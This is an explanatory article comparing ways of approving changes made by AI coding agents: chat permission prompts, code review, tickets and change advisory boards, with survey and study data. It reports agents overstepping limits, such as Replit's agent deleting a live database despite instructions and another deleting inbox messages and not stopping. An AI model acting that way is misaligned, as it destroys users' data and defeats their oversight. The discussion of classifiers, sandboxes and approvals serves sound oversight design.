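# Approving changes made by AI agents: chat prompts, code review, tickets and change boards

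## How a change made by an AI agent gets approved

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands, with little step-by-step direction. In software work, those actions produce changes, which are alterations to code, configuration, data or a running system that someone can record and approve as a unit. Organisations had procedures for approving changes long before AI agents. Programmers review each other's code, operations staff file tickets, and in some companies a committee reviews planned changes to live systems. Agents added another kind of approval, in which the agent asks the user a question in a chat window and waits for the answer.

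### From edit to release

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, is a typical case. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts and verifies the result. If told to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the errors, find, read and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on the result of the last one and can chain dozens together. It works through a terminal and can run any command that its user could run there, so it can reach databases and cloud services if the user's machine has access to them.

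Code changes usually go through more steps before they affect anyone. The agent works on a branch, a separate line of the codebase, and saves its edits there as commits. The lines it has added and removed make up the diff. The agent or its user then opens a pull request, which proposes the change to the rest of the team. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a pull request shows reviewers the description and discussion, the commits, the diff, the results of automated checks, and a box listing what still blocks the change, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. Automated checks, often called continuous integration (CI), are tests and analyses that run on every proposed change. The merge adds the change to the shared codebase, and a release puts it on the systems that customers use, sometimes within minutes and sometimes on a schedule. If something breaks, the team rolls back to the earlier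 version, often by reverting the merge.

Some changes skip most of this process. An agent with a database password can alter live data with a single command, without a diff or pull request. Such actions are also harder to undo. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can reverse the edit, but Anthropic warns that these snapshots don't cover actions on databases, outside services or deployments. Reviewing those actions afterwards may be too late.

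### The four forms of approval

Chat approval is permission that a user gives during an agent's session, usually for one action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most file edits and commands. A sample prompt from Anthropic shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and four choices: yes, yes without asking again for commands of that form, yes with a switch to auto mode, and no. In auto mode, the user no longer makes most of these decisions, because a second model, the classifier, reviews actions and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a research preview. By late 2026 it was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, though users and organisations can choose another mode. OpenAI offers a similar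 choice for its coding agent, Codex. The customer sets when Codex asks for approval and whether the user or a reviewer agent answers.

Code review is an examination of the diff, normally by someone other than its author and before the merge. It is asynchronous, so the reviewer chooses when to look at the change after the author proposes it. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace the practice back to the formal inspection meetings of the 1970s, which had moderators and checklists. Later research weakened the case for meeting because it showed that reviewers found most defects while preparing alone. Today a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. An approval becomes a gate, a point that a change cannot pass until some condition holds, only when the repository has branch protection. These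 settings block a merge until the required approvals and checks are present. GitHub records the state of the diff at approval and can cancel the approval if the diff later changes. That cancellation is optional, and by default the rules do not apply to administrators, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*.

In ticketed approval, the approver signs off on a written change request. The form in *Create change request forms*, from the IT software company ServiceNow, has fields for the justification, implementation plan, risk analysis, test plan and "backout plan" for undoing the work. *Change Management*, the software company GitLab's published procedure for its own changes, exempts ordinary application deployments and any merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) that deploys automatically and can be undone with a revert. It requires a change request for work that carries some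 risk, needs manual steps or affects several departments, and assigns each request one of four levels of criticality. The lowest level needs no approval, while the highest needs approval from a manager or senior engineer on another team and then from the engineer on call when the work starts.

A change advisory board, or CAB, is a committee from outside the delivery team that assesses proposed changes to live systems. The name comes from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. NIST's *configuration control board (CCB)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines a similar body as a group of qualified people responsible for regulating and approving changes throughout a system's life. Some advisory boards also decide whether a change goes ahead. In the workflow that ServiceNow's *Change types* describes, a normal change needs the board's authorisation as well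 as a peer or technical approval, while a routine, low-risk "standard" change is authorised in advance. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's guide to the current version of ITIL, instead gives the decision to a designated "change authority", and the board is available to advise on high-impact changes.

| | Chat approval | Code review | Ticketed approval | Change advisory board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
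| Object of approval | Usually one command or file edit | A diff | A plan for a live change, including how to undo it | A live change, its timing and its risk to the business |
| When | Just before the action | After the work, before the merge | Before the live step | Before the live step, usually after technical approval |
| Approver | The user running the session | Another programmer, sometimes the code's designated owner | A peer, specialist or manager, depending on risk | A committee from outside the delivery team |
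| Evidence | The command or edit, and the conversation so far | Diff, description, discussion, check results | Test runs, risk analysis, rollback and monitoring plans | A summary, a risk rating, the calendar of other changes |
| Must the agent wait? | Yes, the session stops | The merge waits; the agent can take other work | The live step waits | The live step waits |
| Record | Session log and any saved permission rule | Approval and comments on the pull request | The ticket, with its approvals | The board's decision, on the ticket or in minutes |

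The records differ in who can find them. The whole team can see an approval on a pull request, but Claude Code saves each session as a text file on the user's own computer. A company can choose to collect such records centrally. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes exporting logs of prompts, approval decisions and tool results, which OpenAI's security staff use to reconstruct what a user and an agent were trying to do.

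### One column, four approvers

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove a column called `referral_code` from its customer table, because nothing seems to use it. The agent searches the repository and finds no code that reads the column, only its definition. It deletes the definition and writes a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database. The tests pass. But a monthly report in the finance department's dashboard tool reads `referral_code` to calculate what the company owes its partners. That report's query is stored in the dashboard tool, not in the repository, so the agent's search could not have found it.

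The user in the chat sees the edit, the new migration file and then a command that runs the migration on a test database. Because the user asked for the column to be removed, nobody is better placed to judge the purpose of the change, and the user can immediately ask the agent how it established that the column was unused. The approval prompt shows little more than the command itself. If the session also has access to the live database, a single setting may determine which database the command runs on, and approving it for the live one would delete the column's data immediately. Auto mode's classifier blocks production migrations by default. In Manual mode, a user who had earlier chosen "don't ask again" for the migration command might see no prompt.

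The code reviewer gets a short diff, a description stating that the column is unused, and passing checks. A reviewer who knows databases might object to the timing, because copies of the application that are already running can still expect the column while the new version rolls out. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* therefore spreads a removal over three releases. The first makes the code ignore the column, the second drops the column, and the third removes the instruction to ignore it. HashiCorp's *Terraform Cloud Degradation* (2024) reports that the infrastructure company's engineers renamed an unused column in a routine migration they believed was safe, and the application produced errors during the deployment. Good reviewers can catch that sort of fault from the diff, but not the problem with the finance report, because no line of the diff has anything to do with the report.

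Approving a ticket involves different checks. GitLab's *Platform Leadership Review Guidelines* tell the approver of a high-criticality request to confirm that the same steps have already run outside production, that an engineer unfamiliar with the change could carry out the rollback, and that the plan defines success. They reject "revert the change" as too vague for a rollback plan. This matters for a dropped column, because reverting the code restores the column's definition but not its contents. The ticket may therefore lead someone to take a backup, which would let the finance department recover its data later, but the department would probably get no warning beforehand. The test environment may well have no finance dashboard, the error graphs would stay flat on the day, and the risk analysis can include only the dependencies its author knew about.

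The board sees the least of the code, perhaps one agenda line about removing an unused customer column, with a date and a risk rating. But someone from finance or the data team may sit on the board or receive its agenda, and may recognise the column's name. Of the four routes, the board is the most likely to reach the right answer, but only if the change gets that far. Stanford University IT's *Change Impacts and Risks* describes a calculator that turns five weighted answers into a risk level, so the board can concentrate on the top two levels. Anyone who believes a column is unused will give answers that produce a low score.

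The reliable way to find the report is to check who queries the database. GitLab's *Evaluating if data pipeline can be deprecated* describes such a check for the company's own data pipelines, which involves tracing the tables that draw on the data, seeing whether anyone has queried them in the last 60 days, and listing the connected dashboards. A 60-day window would catch a monthly report but might miss an annual one. Any of the four approvers could demand this evidence, but none of the four forms of approval routinely produces it.

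### What approval is for

Approval has purposes besides catching faults, the only one apparent in the finance report. DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, names two important goals, lowering the risk of changes and satisfying regulators. Regulations often require separation of duties, meaning that the person who makes a change may not be the only person who approves it. This requirement is about responsibility, which an approval can serve without catching any faults. The US government's catalogue of security controls similarly addresses accountability. Its rule on configuration changes, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, requires organisations to approve or disapprove proposed changes, document the decisions and keep the records.

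Approval also keeps other people informed. Kamalı and colleagues list spreading knowledge through a team among the aims of code review, along with mentoring and common standards. DORA considers change advisory boards well suited to notifying teams about changes and coordinating between them, but poorly placed to judge the details because their members are too far from the work. In the customer table case, the board's best chance of preventing the fault was likewise to tell the right person about the change.

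Chat approval serves at most one of these purposes well. It can stop a bad command before it runs, which no later review can do. But the person who approves the work also asked for it, so there is no independent review unless the organisation treats the agent as the author. Nobody outside the session learns that anything has happened, either. A company that dropped its other procedures because its agents already ask permission would therefore lose more than a duplicate check for faults.

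### Measuring the result

Studies of approval mostly judge it by what happens to changes afterwards. Change failure rate is the share of released changes that cause an incident or that someone has to undo or repair. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, uses a narrower version, the ratio of deployments that need immediate intervention. One deployment can carry many changes, so a rate per deployment can't be compared with a rate per change. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*, dates the measure to DORA's first study in 2014 and notes that the definitions of DORA's metrics have shifted since. Harvey also cautions that comparing a mobile app with a mainframe system can mislead. Comparing two companies' approval procedures by their failure rates alone can mislead too.

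Revert rate is the share of merged changes that a team later undoes. Researchers can often calculate it from a repository's history, but it leaves out every fault that a team fixes with a further change and includes reverts made because plans changed. If the finance department noticed its broken report three weeks later and an engineer restored the column from a backup, the revert rate would stay the same, and the change failure rate would rise only if somebody traced the problem back to the migration.

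Waiting time is the time between a request for approval and the decision. DORA recommends measuring it for outside bodies, and for local reviewers as approval shifts to them. It is only part of change lead time, which Harvey defines as the time from a commit to its deployment, so a long lead time does not necessarily mean that approvers are slow. In a chat, the wait may last seconds, or much longer if the user is away, and the session is idle until the user responds.

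Failure and revert rates also exclude changes that approvers reject, because those changes are never released. Neither rate therefore reflects the outages that rejections prevented or the good changes they blocked.

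## Approving an agent's actions one at a time in the chat

When the model proposes a command, Claude Code compares its text with rules set by the user or the organisation. Many actions never produce a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules. The first match decides the outcome, even if a later rule is more specific. A company that denies every command for Amazon's cloud therefore can't allow one harmless command as an exception. If no rule matches, Manual mode still allows read-only actions, such as listing a folder or searching text, without a prompt. When the agent joins several commands in one line, each part needs permission, so an allow rule for the first doesn't cover the second.

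The program enforces these rules regardless of the model's output. An instruction in the chat, such as "don't touch the live database", is weaker because it only affects what the model tries to do.

The user can attach a comment to the answer. If the user refuses and gives a reason, the agent receives the reason and continues, but a refusal without a comment normally stops it. If the user chooses "Don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code writes an allow rule to a settings file, and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository. For file edits, the permission ends with the session. The rule matches the text of the shell command, and the same text can have different effects on different days. That is how the migration command for the customer table could run on the live database without a prompt.

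Other companies divide the decision differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask for a yes or no, or hand the action back so that a person can change its details.

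### How users answer

Users approve nearly every prompt. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% in August. Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written their own allow rules for shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

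People let Claude Code run without any manual approval more often as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as newcomers approving each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though the company also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Interrupting is also a weaker safeguard than approving each action, because the agent can finish a deletion before anyone has read the command.

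Developers differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. But about three quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

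Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, from reading secrets to running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who read diffs did look more closely at four of the seven types, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to say they often approved something without close review (70%, against 43% of those who had not). That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. All of these results are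 self-reported by volunteers.

The usual explanation is approval fatigue, a loss of attention as prompts pile up. It resembles habituation, in which people respond less to something as it is repeated. Salerno and colleagues cite older work in which repeated exposure to security warnings reduced attention, and studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them. This is only indirect evidence about programmers, who may well understand the commands they are asked to approve.

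### What the approval rate leaves out

A high approval rate doesn't show that users approve requests they should refuse. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are harmful. A user who judges every request correctly approves 990, or 99%, while a user who refuses 30 at random approves 97% and on average stops fewer than one of the ten harmful requests. The important measure is the share of harmful requests that users refuse, and two experiments published in August 2026 are relevant to it.

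Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused six that it allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation.

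Developers doing their own work may well do better than the testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study and had none of their own work at stake. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product, and it does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Even so, developers would have to catch these commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match the classifier.

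Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found people much more alert. Yan recruited 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 served the user's requests and seven went beyond them. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the user's requests, while letting through 94.1% of those the task required. Their answers depended heavily on the action: 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, 35% approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, and 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

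Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language. More than a third of the actions went beyond the task, which gave participants a reason to stay alert, and the session ended after 18 decisions. In a coding session, the prompts are technical, dangerous actions are rare, and there can be dozens of decisions. The two studies also counted different things, since actions that go beyond a request aren't always dangerous. Some participants may have been happy for the assistant to buy a $12 travel insurance policy.

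Yan's experiment also tested a popular remedy, asking for approval less often. For one group, a model automatically approved eight of the required actions and left the participant to decide on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% among participants who answered all 18 prompts. Cutting the number of prompts by almost half did not visibly make participants more careful, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

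There is less evidence from real work. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users could choose their mode, and cautious people may keep manual approval on for the work that can do the most damage. The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the approvals.

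People also disagree about which actions a user should refuse. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) found only moderate agreement among reviewers about which of 125 agent actions, weighted towards difficult cases, were risky (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Turan then modelled a reviewer who tires as questions accumulate. In the model, asking more questions improves safety up to a point and then reduces it. This result follows from assumptions about fatigue, not observations of people. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers makes the assumption more believable, but it doesn't show where the turning point lies.

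### Stopping an action that nobody can undo

The user in the chat knows what they meant by a request, while a later reviewer often has to guess. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user told an agent "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A reviewer could not tell from the command alone whether it was the right job, but the user might know immediately.

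Developers seem to intervene in the session mostly to make this kind of correction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked for. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

The user is also present before the action takes effect. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an app on the coding platform Replit, reported that Replit's agent had deleted the app's live database. He had told it to make no more changes without permission. The deletion didn't go through a pull request, so a code reviewer would have had nothing to examine, and a review the next morning could only have shown what was missing. Lemkin recovered the data by rolling back the database.

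Yan describes a similar case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting" and it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox, then didn't stop when told to. In both cases the user had asked to be consulted, but only in an instruction to the model. A prompt enforced by the surrounding program would have held each deletion until the user answered. That is the best argument for chat approval, but it applies to a small share of what agents do. In the autonomy study, Anthropic used Claude to classify almost a million actions taken through its developer interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A prompt for every edit and command uses most of the user's attention on actions that someone could reverse later.

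The prompt may also leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains.

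Individual steps can look harmless even when the task as a whole is a mistake. In the customer table case, each request is reasonable by itself, but the approver is never asked whether anything outside the repository reads the column.

The approver also wants the job done. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that checking requests cancels out the speed of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A user who asked for the column's removal probably shares the agent's assumption that nothing needs it, a problem that separation of duties is meant to address. Colleagues may also have little record of the agent's actions to review afterwards. Only 20% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

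### Sandboxes, classifiers and plans

A sandbox reduces the need for prompts by restricting what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one built on operating system features. Commands can read and write in the project's folder but can't modify files outside it, and they can connect only to approved servers. The limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts, even if the user doesn't know what it contains. If the agent needs something outside these limits, the user gets a prompt. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but this figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

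The file and network limits depend on each other. An agent with open network access could send out sensitive files, and one with free access to the file system could tamper with the sandbox. In a later engineering post, Anthropic says it has put more effort into such containment than into supervising individual actions, because any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail. However, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and some work needs the access it removes. For the customer table, a sandbox with no route to the live database would have kept the agent from dropping the column during the session. But the sandbox would not have alerted anyone to the finance report, and the same migration could still have reached the live system through the normal release process.

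Action classifiers make the yes-or-no decision in place of the user. In the version of auto mode that Anthropic described in March, reading files and editing them inside the project needed no check, since people can review those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions went to the classifier. A fast first stage gave a one-word verdict and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, a slower second stage reasoned through the case and could overturn the verdict. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive justification couldn't influence the decision. After a block, the agent was told the reason and looked for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision went back to the user.

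Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The classifier also missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the branch's history. These cases are subtler than the plainly dangerous commands in the tester study, and they show that a classifier can have trouble judging what the user has authorised, which the user knows best.

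Anthropic therefore said in March that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every prompt carefully. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar mode. Its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in that mode.

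When an agent proposes a plan, the user can accept it or ask for something different before the work starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and identified this kind of joint planning as one of four ways they oversee agents, alongside setting limits in advance, watching the work and checking the result. People engage with plans much more than with single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests. Much of the 39% is presumably disagreement about the approach, so it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch. But some mistakes are easier to see at this stage. If the plan is to search the repository and then drop the customer column, the user can ask about reports outside the repository.

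A plan rarely lists every command, so the actions that follow still need limits or checks. People can also set rules in advance for whole categories of action, but in Yan's experiment, the group that did this blocked actions that went beyond the task at a rate about 20 percentage points lower than the group that was asked about every action. The rule-setting group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions until the agent was already working. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task.

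## Change advisory boards and ticketed approvals

With ticketed approval, someone describes the whole change in advance, and people other than the one running the agent decide whether and when it goes ahead, often days later. Companies created this procedure for servers and databases shared by many teams, where one team's upgrade could stop another team's work.

### From request to review

Someone first files a request that gives the reason for the change, the steps and a way to undo it. The requester, or a tool, then sets a risk level, which determines how many people must review the request. If a change to the customer table is rated low-risk, the request might never reach anyone who knows about the finance report.

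During assessment, a database specialist might check how long the migration will lock the table, while the owners of connected systems look for anything that depends on the column. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, has reviewed how they change their systems. Its report *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) found that firms with fewer failed changes drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to understand what a change might affect.

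A change manager then schedules the change to avoid other teams' work and busy periods such as the end of the month. Some companies allow changes only in fixed windows. The board approves the request, rejects it, postpones it or asks for more information. *The New Change Management*, by the technology research and advisory firm Forrester, describes the classic version, in which the requester appears before a board that meets every two weeks.

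Once the board has approved the change, an engineer carries out the steps, runs the agreed checks and rolls the change back if they fail. A later review compares the result with the plan, but companies often neglect it. The software companies Puppet and CircleCI surveyed more than 2,400 people in technical jobs for their *2020 State of DevOps Report*, which identified a group of firms that relied heavily on committees and manual checks and had little automation. These firms reviewed few of their changes afterwards, so they had little chance to learn whether their approvals had been right.

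The paperwork for a change can take far more work than the change itself. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a manager at Morgan Stanley, where one engineer found that releasing a single line of code took three work tickets, a change ticket and 81 steps. This is one engineer's count, and one of the article's contributors runs a company that sells software to address this problem.

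### Standard, normal and emergency changes

The ITIL guidance sorts changes into three types, all defined in the FCA's glossary, so that not every change needs the full procedure. A normal change goes through the complete process. An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, for example to end a major incident or install a security fix, and takes a faster route. A standard change is common and low-risk, follows a set procedure and already has authorisation. Many firms also label some changes "major", meaning high in risk or impact, and these usually need approval from both management and the board.

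Emergency changes take a faster route to approval. In the FCA's data, firms made over 33,000 of them in 2019, and 1.5% caused a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other types of change. The FCA suggests this figure may be too low, because staff often make emergency changes while an incident is already open and may not record another. Some firms classed almost 20% of their changes as emergencies. The FCA found a link between emergency changes and old technology, but people in a hurry will also be tempted to call a change an emergency to get it approved sooner. DORA advises companies to make the ordinary process fast and reliable enough to use in an emergency.

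For agents, the standard change matters most, because one approval covers every later instance. Suppose a company's agents renew the security certificates on 400 servers every two months. Treating each renewal as a normal change would require people to decide on 2,400 almost identical requests a year. If renewal is a standard change, they examine the procedure once, checking which servers it covers, which commands it uses, which test must pass and what happens when the test fails. Each renewal can still have a ticket, but nobody needs to deliberate over it. Forrester notes that some release tools already create and update change tickets automatically.

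A user who chooses "don't ask again" in a chat also approves a class of actions, but the resulting rule covers any command that matches its text, and nobody else examines it. A standard change covers a written procedure that other people have checked, including the conditions for using it. Meta approves whole classes of code change on a similar principle.

Agents don't fit the definition perfectly, because an agent may improvise when something goes wrong, while a script runs the same steps every time. If a certificate renewal fails and the agent edits the firewall to get it working, the ticket still looks routine, but nobody approved the firewall change. Telling the agent to follow the procedure won't reliably prevent this, for the same reason that "confirm before acting" failed in the chat. The agent's credentials should allow only the approved steps, and anything else should require a new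 request. An agent that files its own requests also shouldn't decide which of them are standard.

Removing unused columns could suit a standard change because companies do it often and the steps hardly vary. The risk is that a column judged unused is still in use. The procedure would be safer if it required a check of recent queries before every removal and sent the request to a person if anyone outside the application had read the column.

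### What the law and auditors require

Many rules require separation of duties, and a change board is only one way to comply. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) cites the payment card industry's security standard and the US government's risk management framework as examples of such rules. Companies often keep boards, though, because they believe a regulator or auditor demands them.

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. Section 404 requires a public company's management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and larger companies must also have an outside auditor examine those controls. A change to a billing or accounting system can alter the figures a company reports, so auditors look for evidence that the company authorised and tested such changes and that programmers couldn't bypass those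 steps. The Act does not mention change boards, tickets or code review.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses how a service company, such as a cloud host, protects its customers' systems and data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria. Criterion CC8.1 requires the company to authorise, design, develop or acquire, configure, document, test, approve and implement changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures to meet its objectives. It does not set a number of approvers or require a two-person review.

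The company's own policy can hold it to a stricter standard than the criterion does, because the auditor tests the controls the company says it has. If the policy requires a second engineer to review every change, the company needs to show that review even for a change an agent made overnight. A company that wants agents to make some changes without individual review should rewrite its policy first.

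According to Puppet and CircleCI, many auditors and security specialists believe the rules forbid anyone who can add code to a repository from releasing it. Puppet and CircleCI argue that a company can often satisfy the rules instead by automating deployment, requiring someone other than the author to approve each change, and keeping access controls and good logs. DORA likewise recommends code review before the merge, with a record of who wrote and who approved each change. It also suggests automated limits that even an approved change can't exceed, such as a cap on how much it may raise computing costs.

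When an agent writes a change, the author is less clear. A developer might tell an agent what to build and then approve the agent's pull request. The record shows two accounts, but one person controlled the work throughout, which separation-of-duties rules exist to prevent. It is safer to treat the developer as the author and require someone else's approval. Even then, a ticket entry proves only that an account approved the change, and a person may not have read it.

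### What surveys and records show about boards

Most of the evidence against boards comes from surveys by the researchers behind DORA. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* analysed more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries, which it acknowledges were not a truly random sample. Teams that needed an outside body to approve changes before release delivered much more slowly, and the effect on failed changes was negligible. Review by colleagues on the technical team was among the five best predictors of IT performance.

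*Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, an article from Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, says the best-known version of the finding appeared in a 2018 book that drew on the surveys from 2014 to 2017. *Chapter 7*, a reader's notes on the book, lists the survey's four descriptions of an approval process: an outside body approved all production changes, only high-risk changes needed approval, colleagues reviewed changes, or there was no approval process. Teams with peer review or no process performed better, and teams that sent everything to an outside body performed worse. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not significantly correlated with performance.

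Forsgren, Humble and Kim report in *Accelerate* (2018) that external approval was correlated with longer lead times, less frequent deployment and slower recovery from failures, but not with change failure rate. They conclude that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

In DORA's 2019 survey, which again covered formal approval, respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. It did find support for the idea that approval could increase risk, because more approvals slow delivery and lead teams to release larger batches less often, so more can go wrong in each release. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers,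 so a company can gain something just by explaining its existing process.

DORA's current guidance on approvals relies on the 2019 survey, which predates today's coding agents. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI now improves throughput but often reduces stability. If changes fail more often when AI helps write them, a check that was not worth its delay in 2019 might be worth it now, but the older surveys can't show whether it is.

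The FCA had better data on failures, because it used firms' own records of changes and incidents as well as questionnaires. It collected 18 measures from each of 23 firms in wholesale finance, retail finance and insurance, and studied a year's complete logs from four more. The firms made over a million changes in 2019, and 1.6% of them resulted in an incident. Of the nearly 68,000 major changes, 3.8% did. Boards were a key control on major changes, yet they approved over 90% of those they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year. The FCA said this "raises questions over the effectiveness" of boards as a check, and suggested that many were acting more like flight controllers, coordinating changes without inspecting them.

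In Forrester's survey, effective change management had one of the strongest correlations with availability, the share of time that systems are running. Referring all changes to a board, whatever their risk, had no correlation with availability, business results or change failure rate. The correlation with availability doesn't show that effective change management prevents outages, because people at a company with few outages will probably think well of its change management.

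### How strong is the case against boards?

A high approval rate proves little about a board's judgement, just as it proved little about approvals in the chat. If 3% of the proposals that reach a board are bad, a perfect board still approves 97%, so the FCA's figure of over 90% is compatible with excellent judgement. The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend. A firm that made 2,500 major changes a year and had the average incident rate would have had about 95 incidents from them. If its board reviewed all the changes and rejected none, it approved every change that caused those incidents.

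Such a board could still have prevented other failures by asking for a better rollback plan or moving a change to a quieter night, and the FCA's count of rejections would not capture this. But the board probably lacked the time to examine each change closely. The FCA's figures imply around 50 major changes per firm each week, so a single board that met for two hours a week would have less than two and a half minutes for each.

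We can learn almost nothing about boards from comparing major changes with other changes. Firms send changes to a board because they are risky, so we should expect those changes to have a higher incident rate. Participants in the FCA's workshops attributed the difference to the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of splitting them up. Without the boards, the rate might have been the same 3.8% or something higher, such as 6%.

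The same problem affects the DORA surveys. Suppose 10% of changes at large banks would fail without a board, and boards reduce this to 7%. If 7% of changes also fail at small software companies with no boards, a survey will find no correlation between boards and failures, even though the banks' boards prevent three in every ten failures. The 2020 survey by Puppet and CircleCI shows that companies with heavy and light approvals do differ in size and industry. In the group with heavy approvals and little automation, 40% of respondents worked at firms with more than 5,000 employees, many of them in finance or healthcare. The group with the lightest committee approval and the most changes written as code consisted mainly of smaller technology companies.

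DORA observes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals, so some of the low performers may have been struggling before they had a formal process. The comparison could also be biased in favour of boards, since a cautious company that sets one up may also test its changes more thoroughly.

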